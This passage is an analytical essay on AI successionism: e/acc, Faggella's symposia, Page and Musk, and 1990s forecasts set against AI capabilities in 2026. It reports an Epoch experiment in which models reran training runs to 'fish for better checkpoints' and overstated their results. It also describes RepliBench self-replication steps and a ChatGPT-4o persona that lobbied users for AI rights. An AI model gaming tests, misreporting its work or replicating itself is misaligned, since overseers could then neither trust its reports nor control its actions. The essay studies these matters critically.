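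Sutton also sees a political danger in centralized control of AI. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he says that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control" and that fear drives them. He prefers decentralized cooperation, which he calls the source of everything good in the world. Authorities with the power to control all AI could abuse it. But Sutton also predicts that power will flow to the most intelligent. If it does, humans may soon have little to offer AI in return, as Hendrycks feared, which makes the cooperation Sutton hopes for less likely.

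### The people who have not agreed

Most people have had no say in whether AI should replace humanity. Teslo notes that some of those building AI hope for a "handover", in which a benevolent AI takes control of humanity's future while humans live on in comfort. She finds it difficult to see what role the consent of most of humanity plays in this. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if he were satisfied that it was fully aligned. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports that the public strongly opposes a handover.

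Replacing humanity with AI would need wider agreement than an ordinary decision because it couldn't be undone. A successionist could reply that every generation lives with decisions made before it was born, without its consent. But later generations can usually reverse a law or leave a country. They couldn't reverse a permanent handover to AI, and if humans went extinct, there would be no later human generations. Even a majority that wants its own family lines to end has no right to make that choice for everyone else.

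Bentham's Bulldog defends handing control to AIs, but only if humans survive and the AIs reflect on moral questions and change their minds for good reasons. Before taking charge of the world, the AIs would have to show that they were not scheming, that their preferences were stable and that they could run something smaller, such as a company. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if digital minds turn out to have interests, keeping humans in control could disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Humans could keep the resources near Earth and leave distant space to the AIs.

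Dividing space this way would leave people a say over what they care about most. But the essay's suggestion of giving digital minds political rights has a practical flaw. If each mind had one vote, the 16 billion machines in the earlier example would outvote 8 billion humans, and whoever could afford more copies would have more votes. Handing over power by election would then favor whoever made copies fastest, even if others were wiser or better liked.

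### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, accepts that most possible successors would be bad and asks what a good one would be like. According to a 2025 *Wired* article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, he thinks advanced AI should aim at an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". At the San Francisco symposium the article describes, he named two traits that such a "worthy successor" must have:

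- It is conscious.
- It has "autopoiesis", by which he means that it can keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience.

He has also described it as more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more morally valuable.

Greater ability does not give a being greater moral value. A tyrant may be more capable than his victims and better at surviving without mattering more than they do. Requiring a successor to be conscious would rule out Nick Bostrom's "Disneyland without children", a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to benefit from it. But a conscious, constantly changing successor could still be cruel.

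Faggella argues that life should increase "potentia", roughly the full range of powers that help a thing persist. *Alignment and succession* argues that every such measure of value breaks down when someone maximizes it. Complexity, for example, is greatest in random noise on one common definition. A reader replied that Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future, such as an open and varied one, rather than proposing a quantity to maximize. On that reading, his question is a good one, but his two traits don't answer it.

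Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" that companies will be able to build AIs designed to win people's sympathy. If people gladly hand the world to the AI that seems most lovable, they may choose one that is merely good at appearing lovable.

Christiano thought people find succession attractive because they compare AIs with children, but he thought it just as accurate to compare them with companies. One could picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing its own strange version of profit, instead of artificial children doing so and making their own strange art. He wanted to show that nobody can tell from a comparison alone whether an AI would be a good successor, and he did not claim that either picture was right.

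He called an AI that did not pursue human goals a good successor if handing it the future would still be reasonable. This is a stricter test than whether the AI deserves kindness, because an AI could deserve decent treatment and still be unfit to control the future.

Christiano also speculated about how people could find one. They might evolve a whole civilization inside a simulation and hand over the future only if its members would have done the same for creatures like us had the roles been reversed. The attraction is that people would be following a rule they would want others to follow towards them. But the simulated creatures might guess what the test was for and pretend to be generous, and evolving them could involve a vast amount of suffering.

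Joe Carlsmith takes a position between permanent human rule and replacement. In an interview summarized in Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Carlsmith describes the worthy successor as a wiser civilization rather than a single machine. AI would help people think more clearly and do better philosophy, bringing them closer to what is actually good. People might eventually decide that very different minds should shape the future, but only after learning far more than anyone knows now.

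Carlsmith's proposal lets people investigate open questions about consciousness before they do anything permanent. It also gives people who disagree about population ethics time to find out who is wrong or agree on a compromise. Its weakness is that people would be relying on AI to make them wiser. If the AI gave subtly slanted advice, people could come to welcome their own replacement without having learned anything, and they might mistake their change of mind for wisdom.

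## The people who want an AI successor and their opponents, 2013–2026

Until about 2010, people argued for machine successors mostly in books, essays and talks. Over the next fifteen years, the idea reached the leaders of technology companies, and its supporters adopted a slogan and held meetings devoted to it. It also attracted opponents with money and political connections.

### What Larry Page said to Elon Musk

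Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, had been friends for more than a decade when they fell out over AI. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), places the quarrel at a party for Musk's 44th birthday in California in July 2015. Sitting by a fire pit after dinner, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines. He expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources one day, and the best to win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. Minsky had made a similar accusation in 1993, when he called Horgan a racist.

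In *The control key* (Readly, 2023), an article for *Time*, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson instead places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Later articles mixed the two versions. Business Insider, as quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), placed Musk's retort that he was "pro-human" at the 2015 party, although Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* traces it to Isaacson's book, which dates it to 2013.

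The two men may have had this argument more than once. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to stay at Page's house and talk to him about AI safety late into the night (Fortune, 2023). In April 2026 Musk testified that OpenAI, which he helped to found in late 2015, exists because Page called him a specieist. That is plausible if Page said it in July 2015, and less so if Musk had had two years to react.

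Most of the story comes from Musk, who had an interest in telling it. He was suing OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit mission, and the quarrel helped him explain to the jury what that mission had been (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). OpenAI's lawyers said he had lost a power struggle and now ran a competitor.

Other people's accounts offer some support. Metz and colleagues interviewed two of the party guests, and the physicist Max Tegmark described Page's views in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In the passage recalled in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page argues passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. Tegmark is not neutral, since he campaigns against the risks of AI and Musk gave $10 million to his institute in 2015,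 but he published years before the lawsuit. I trust the accounts of Page's beliefs more than any particular version of what he said by the fire.

Page hoped that the best minds would win, but a competition for resources selects minds that are good at getting resources, and these might include Carlsmith's locusts.

Musk responded to Page by backing OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but its chatbot, ChatGPT, started a commercial race in which Google hurried to release a rival. Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that the people who say they fear AI most are among the most determined to build it.

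### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, using the pseudonym Beff Jezos, announced a new movement on Twitter called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the first reactions as a mixture of approval, criticism and bafflement. In diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, Verdon recalled that the founders met in audio chats about the meaning of life. They bonded by mocking AI safety advocates and effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI.

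Verdon and a pseudonymous co-founder set out their reasoning that July. As Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, present it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one of them, because living things use energy to make copies of themselves.
2. Intelligence serves the same process by helping living things find resources.
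3. Capitalism is a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to the organizations that make most use of them.
4. Nobody can understand such a complex system well enough to steer it from the top, and attempts to do so suppress the variety it needs to adapt.
5. So people should let the system adapt by itself and help it go faster, following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations.

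The first step draws on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter behaves when energy flows through it. Even if the founders read the physics correctly, it describes what tends to happen, not what is good. A forest fire turns energy into entropy much faster than a forest does, but nobody prefers the fire for that reason. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

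The fourth step is better. The founders support it with Fisher's theorem, a result from biology about how fast natural selection works. In its simplest form it is the Price equation that Hendrycks used, with fitness itself, *w*, as the trait. Average fitness then rises in one generation by

Var(*w*) / *W*,

which is the variance of fitness divided by its average.

Suppose half of an economy consists of companies that stay the same size each year (*w* = 1) and the other half consists of companies that triple (*w* = 3). The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so after a year the average rises by 0.5 to 2.5, because the fast growers now make up three-quarters of the economy. If a regulator had forced every company to grow at the same rate, the average would not have risen.

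That is a real argument for letting people experiment. But the arithmetic is the same if the fast growers triple by cheating their customers. A law against cheating would reduce the variance and slow the growth, and most people would be better off. People need some standard other than growth to decide which kinds of variety to keep, and the founders don't offer one.

On human replacement, the founders write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon considers himself a post-humanist, and the founders argue in their notes that intelligence has to move into non-biological materials to spread to the stars. Like Farmer and Belin in 1990, they compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe.

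They do not call for killing anyone or predict that humans will die out. Moving intelligence into other materials could even include uploading people. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This account is second-hand, but nothing in the notes contradicts it.

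The founders also don't say what should protect humans if they lose the competition. They expect it to favour higher forms of intelligence and want nobody to steer it. They tell readers not to worry about Good's zombie world because, they say, machines that feel nothing would lose to conscious ones. This relies on a guess that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold. If the guess is wrong, unconscious machines might win, and people who had followed the founders' advice would have given up the means to stop them.

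The slogan soon attracted well-known supporters. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Not all of them were successionists. Much of e/acc is a case against regulation, which investors can like for reasons unrelated to AI succession. Andreessen declared in his manifesto that humans are "masters of technology, not mastered by technology", a belief at odds with handing control to machines.

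### Two symposia

Daniel Faggella, who hopes for a "worthy successor" to humanity, held the first of two symposia in June 2025 at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes his claim that the guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do anything a human mind can. Faggella was describing his own event and may have exaggerated.

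Faggella said he organized the event because the big laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity but have no incentive to talk about it. This is at best half right, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in May 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction. However, they have not publicly discussed whether extinction might be acceptable.

The second symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted. She reports that people came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy.

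One speaker, Brad Carson, was there to disagree. He is a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. He said he wanted AI to be a tool that allows humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thought that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences better than any human can imagine, people should consider letting it. The audience applauded loudly.

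Faggella's torch comparison doesn't by itself imply the end of humanity, because lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first. He needs another premise, such as Shiller's claim that machines and humans would compete for the same limited resources. His argument also requires the machines to be conscious, because otherwise there is no flame to pass on.

Over drinks on a hotel balcony afterwards, Samuel found that some guests hoped to improve humans and preserve some version of them, while others wanted descendants that had left humanity behind altogether. A biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, and added that only a select group of humans would make it through. In 1929, Bernal had expected a similar split, but he had also considered what the altered humans might do to everybody else.

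A researcher from a major AI company went further and said that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and so, in a sense, the human spirit would live on. This is a weaker form of Moravec's argument about culture, because a text can survive without anyone who cares what it says. The same reasoning would make it some consolation if only books survived, with nobody left to read them.

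### How many people agree?

Samuel writes that this is "not a fringe view" and that it is becoming highly influential. In the October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot excerpts, David A. Price called it a niche position with some influential supporters. Jaron Lanier told him that few people believe it but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier had also heard people at AI conferences complain that having children makes people too committed to the human species.

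These descriptions can all be true, since a small group can have a lot of influence. But they rest on what people said at parties, conferences and invitation-only meetings. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) includes another account of this kind. A European AI researcher who had been a guest at a Silicon Valley dinner told Spinney that the host had congratulated his guests on belonging to the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically, because people could now upload their minds. The researcher was paraphrasing the host, and nobody knows how many of the other guests agreed with him.

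A full symposium is poor evidence that successionism is common among AI researchers. If only 2 percent of 20,000 researchers were successionists, that would still be 400 people, enough to fill several symposia. Some guests also come to argue, as Carson did, or to report on the event.

A useful survey would need carefully worded questions, because someone who agrees that AI may one day replace humans might be picturing uploaded grandchildren, a comfortable retirement under AI rule or an empty Earth. Samuel guesses that the average person would find the successionists' answers repugnant. Williams reports strong public opposition even to a handover in which humans survive, and people who oppose that would presumably object even more to extinction.

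### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the argument about gradual disempowerment, asked why anyone would come to believe that AI should succeed humanity. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) argues that beliefs spread when they make people feel better, whether or not they are true. People who build AI have usually heard that it might be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Even if nothing goes wrong, they may expect machines to make their own talents pointless. In his account, successionism relieves this discomfort by letting them believe that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good.

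Kulveit admits that other beliefs do this too, and more often. Many people in the industry tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Unlike these beliefs, successionism also offers comfort about becoming obsolete. A programmer who thinks AI is perfectly safe may still be sad that it writes better code than he does, but if he sees the AI as his child, he can be proud of it.

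Kulveit thinks successionists build their case from ideas that were already popular. The charge of speciesism comes from the campaigns against racism, and the guilt about what humans have done to the planet comes from environmentalism. Successionists also claim that history is moving in their direction, which he says every genocidal ideology has claimed. That is only a weak reason for suspicion, since many abolitionists also believed history was moving in their direction.

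Readers raised a more serious objection in the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. One pointed out that the same method can be used against almost any belief, including Kulveit's own. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has suggested that people enjoy worrying about AI because it makes them feel they possess an important secret. Another commenter complained that it is an old trick to say an idea spreads because it is convenient for one's enemies, and that calling this memetics adds no evidence.

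Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and almost no philosophers endorse the versions he had in mind. He argued that because ethics is so hard, people can find a profound-sounding reason for nearly any conclusion they already want. But Shiller is a philosopher, and he gave reasons for replacement that deserve an answer whatever his motives were.

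At most, Kulveit's account justifies reading successionists' arguments with extra care. When a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, doctors read the results more closely, but they don't conclude that the drug fails. If his account is right, successionism should be more common the closer people work to advanced AI. A survey could test this, but it would have to ask when people adopted the belief, because those who already like the idea of a machine successor may be more likely to go into AI.

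Kulveit's most useful direct counter-argument is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good. A person can accept the modest claim and still try to prevent a default succession. Kulveit also noted that some personas of ChatGPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights. This gives some support to Christiano's worry that people might choose a successor for its charm.

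### A new humanism, or a charge of extinctionism

Samuel thinks that opponents need a new humanism as well as rebuttals. She writes in Vox that the usual kind defends humans as they are now and offers little guidance on what they should become. Her example of the usual kind is Pope Leo's 2026 encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, in which he urges people to "remain profoundly human". Samuel takes this to mean using technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. She objects that humans have never stayed the same, since even farming changed the shape of their jaws. She therefore agrees with the successionists that people must decide which changes to accept.

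She rejects replacement on the grounds that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". On this view, humans can object to being replaced by a machine without proving that they outrank it. But conscious machines would be valuable to themselves in the same way. That would be a reason to treat them well and share the world with them, but not a reason for either side to let the other replace it.

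Samuel is less convincing about politics. She warns that successionists are building power with help from billionaires who want to escape democratic governments, and she mentions Musk's plans for space colonies. But billionaires can want to escape governments without wanting to get rid of people. Musk broke with Page over AI succession, and Samuel herself places him among those who want to merge with AI.

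Other critics call the outlook pro-extinctionism. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton's view that machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. The poet and critic Adam Kirsch had already described a "revolt against humanity" in which technology enthusiasts converge with radical environmentalists, according to The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*.

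The label fits Shiller, who argued that people should peacefully bring about humanity's extinction. It fits Sutton and the researcher on the balcony less well, because they would accept extinction but do not seem to want it for its own sake. It fits the founders of e/acc worst, because they never say that humans should disappear. They are more fairly accused of recklessness, since they want to speed up a competition that humans might lose and have no plan for that outcome.

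## How the forecasts of the 1990s compare with AI in December 2026

Writers who expected machines to succeed humanity often gave dates, and many of those dates have now passed.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Expected date | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10,000 computer performs 10 trillion operations a second | About 2020 or 2030 | Right, and early |
| Moravec, 1995 | Robots repair cars and clean bathrooms | Around 2010 | Wrong: household robots in 2010 mostly vacuumed floors |
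| Moravec, 1995 | Robots do every job at least as well as people | Around 2040 | Open |
| Farmer and Belin, 1990 | Computers match the brain, at a trillion bits a second | About 2025 | Right, and early |
| Farmer and Belin, 1990 | A new class of evolving organisms | 2040 to 2090 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Within 30 years, or by 2030 at the latest | Not by 2023, open for 2030 |
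| Kurzweil, 1999 | $4,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2019 | Wrong, by his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 buys the computing power of 1,000 brains | 2029 | Almost certain to be wrong |
| De Garis, 1989 | Artilects | 2009 to 2039 | Open |
| De Garis, 2005 | A war over artilects kills billions | Later this century | Open |
| Warwick, 1997 | Robots as intelligent as humans | 2007 | Wrong |
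| Warwick, 1997 | Robots more intelligent than humans | By 2047 | Open |

The forecasts about hardware were much more accurate than those about what machines would do with it. Forecasters could extend a steady, decades-long trend in the price of computing, but they had no similar trend for machine intelligence or robots' ability to do housework.

Most of the forecasts that are still open also covered long periods. Farmer and Belin's earliest and latest dates were fifty years apart, and de Garis's were thirty years apart. Vinge took more of a risk, and he will deserve more credit if superhuman intelligence arrives in the next four years. So will Bostrom, who argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that it would arrive within the first third of this century.

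Kurzweil may do better with his other dates. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in written conversation. Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, so Kurzweil hasn't won it yet. He expected the singularity around 2045, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *Technological singularity*.

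### Computing power per dollar

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, and Kurzweil's estimate was 200 times as high. Dividing computing power by price makes it possible to compare their forecasts with real machines.

| | Operations per second | Price | Operations per second per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supercomputers, 1998 | A few trillion | Tens of millions of dollars | About 100,000 |
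| Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes, 2004 | 10 trillion | $6 million | 1.7 million |
| Moravec's 1988 forecast for about 2020 or 2030 | 10 trillion | $10,000 | 1 billion |
| Nvidia graphics card, 2017 | 11 trillion | $700 | 16 billion |
| Moravec's 1999 forecast for about 2030 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 100 billion |
| Nvidia graphics card, 2025 | 105 trillion | $2,000 | 52 billion |
| Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 | 20,000 trillion | $4,000 | 5 trillion |

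The figures for 1998 come from Moravec's draft chapter, and those for 2004 come from his history of his predictions. The graphics card figures are launch prices and speeds for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Moravec's first target was met at least three years before his earliest date. The 2025 card reaches only half of his second target, but $2,000 in 2025 was worth about $1,050 in 1999 dollars, so after inflation his forecast was roughly five years too late. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s. Gwern calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate", though he gives the price as $1,000, a tenth of what Moravec remembered. The 2017 card beat the forecast at either price.

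This was partly luck. A graphics card reaches these speeds only when it does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which doesn't help most ordinary programs. Neural networks, which Moravec had not taken seriously, need that kind of arithmetic.

Farmer and Belin's forecast had an even wider margin. A card that performs 105 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers handles more than 3,000 trillion bits a second, over 3,000 times their estimate for the brain. Their predicted date would hold even if they had underestimated the brain by a factor of 1,000, the largest error they considered.

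Kurzweil was much too optimistic about the price of computing. In 2019 a dollar bought about 20 billion operations a second, a few hundred times less than he expected. His forecast for 2029 requires about 400,000 times as much computing per dollar as the 2025 card provides.

Between 2017 and 2025, computing power per dollar only tripled on this measure, although Moravec had expected it to double every year or so. Chips improved faster at the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, but AI also advanced because companies bought far more chips. Moravec had estimated the price of a machine that could run a mind, but training one takes much more computing than running it. At his rate of 100 trillion operations a second, a human brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first 20 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 300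 times as many, to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The 2025 card would need about 6,000 years to do that training alone.

In 1998, Robin Hanson came close to predicting that computing power for AI would be concentrated in a few hands. Moravec had argued that AI progressed as fast as researchers got better computers. Hanson replied that if so, people could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest (Hanson and Moravec 1998). The field kept its other researchers, but a few companies gathered most of the computing power and built the leading systems.

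### Mathematics before housework

None of these forecasters expected a machine to do research mathematics before robots could reliably load a dishwasher. Moravec knew that housework would be hard to automate, and the observation that reasoning is easier to automate than a small child's perception and movement is called Moravec's paradox. He concluded that AI should begin with robots. He told Hanson that earlier researchers had made a "giant mistake" by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He argued that most thinking was unconscious and that a machine would need both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He expected successive generations of robots to lay the foundation for machine thought, as animals had for human thought.

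He was right about the terabytes, but people had already typed that much text, so language models could learn from it without having a body. There was no comparable record of how people's hands move when they fold a shirt. Practice is also easier in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check millions of attempts overnight, while a robot practising with real plates works slowly and breaks some.

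This reverses the order in Moravec's story, where robots started with manual work and companies automated their managers last. A machine that could outthink its owners but not wash dishes would depend on people for nearly all physical work. It could not start a colony in the asteroids, though it might still gain power through advice, as Good feared.

### Thinking

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

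Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so a machine can now contribute to intellectual work at the highest human level. Penrose predicted that humans would always have to guide computers. Alpöge did guide this one, but less and less as the work went on.

AI models do less well at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This unevenness is an example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel called "strange intelligence."

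### Improving itself

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that speed up the design of better machines. The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI alone raises the pace to

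1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

times the old rate.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast is a bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose the speed of progress is √(*L* × *C*), where *L* is the amount of research work and *C* is computing power. If *C* stays the same, *L* has to grow almost threefold to make progress 1.7 times as fast. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why the speed-up implies more work by AI than it first seems to.

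The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. With the same 80 percent share, AI would then raise the pace to only about 1.3 times the old rate. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Even the public case depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

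Epoch AI tested something harder, whether AI can invent a new training method by itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how it worked:

1. Epoch chose a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.
2. It gave the task to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the paper, and cut them off from the internet.
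3. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.
4. Epoch compared the improvement with what the human method had achieved.

Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its reasoning as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Both also overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models fell short of the paper's result, although they had probably seen the paper in training.

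METR and Epoch could both be right, because AI can speed up research without supplying the ideas. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 55 percent as long, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even instant programming would only double the pace. For a much larger speedup, AI would also have to do the other half of the work, including choosing what to try and judging whether it worked, and Epoch found it weak at both.

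However, Epoch tested only one invention, and its models were older than some that METR examined. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The evidence supports the claim that AI now speeds up its own development, but not yet the claim that AI could continue that development without human researchers.

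### Acting in the physical world

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept whatever notes and programs it had written, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding a number on an abacus. But in 90 attempts all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

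Results on real robots are similar. The robotics company XDOF had models control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

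Dedicated robot models can be far more reliable at a narrow job. In November, Parada (2026) announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind. Two of the company's models ran a humanoid robot that picked metal brackets out of bins on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany and sorted them in the order the line needed. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) noted that Google had not disclosed the number of attempts or how long they took. If 96 percent is the chance of placing one bracket correctly, the robot would fill a set of 20 without a mistake 44 percent of the time.

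In laboratory tests, Google's new robot model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Its predecessor never succeeded at either task. A robot that misses the dustpan about half the time is too unreliable for household cleaning, but this much improvement in one generation of models suggests that the remaining failures may not last long.

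Playground, a company that evaluates robots, reported in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best system had improved more than ninefold in three months, after improving 2.4-fold in the previous year. It measured improvement by the odds of success, which can make progress look larger than it is. A ninefold rise takes a robot from 10 percent to 50 percent, or from 90 percent to just under 99 percent. Playground also found that robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved, but general-purpose language models held the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. In October, Kai Williams (2026) had described a similar surprise in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, when GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture.

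Moravec's order may turn out to be reversed here too, with models that learned from text supplying much of what robots lacked.

### Surviving without people

Machines could run the world while relying on people to repair them, but they could outlast humanity only if they could maintain and reproduce themselves, which they are a long way from doing.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a tape of instructions, a copier for the tape and a builder that makes the new machine. An AI system already has the tape and the copier, because it is a file that is easy to copy, but it relies on human industry to build the hardware it runs on. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. The chips also need data centres, cooling and a power grid, which depend on miners,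 electricians and lorry drivers.

Chips also break often enough to interrupt large training runs. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a run on 16,384 graphics processors stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts automatically, but it could not replace hardware. Faulty processors or their memory caused about 220 of the stoppages. If each of these had been a dead processor that nobody replaced, about 9 percent of the processors would have failed each year, and half would have been gone in less than eight years. An AI that got rid of people before it had robots to do their work would therefore reduce how long it could keep running.

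Copying software onto other people's computers is much easier. Researchers test whether AI models can do it by dividing the job into steps, such as renting a server, obtaining a copy of the model and keeping the copy running. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found in *RepliBench* that the leading models could do many of the steps but had trouble with others, including passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Those models are now well out of date, and current ones can probably do at least as much. But a program that succeeded at every step would still depend on people to build, power and repair the computers it ran on.

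AI's dependence on human workers protects people from being discarded more than it protects their control. Butler's machines also needed people, but kept them as livestock. An AI with money could hire people to run its factories, and a government that relied on AI could order them to. In gradual disempowerment, people still depend on institutions after those institutions can run without them. People who still did the repairs could strike, but the threat would weaken as robots improved.

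### Why current forecasts disagree

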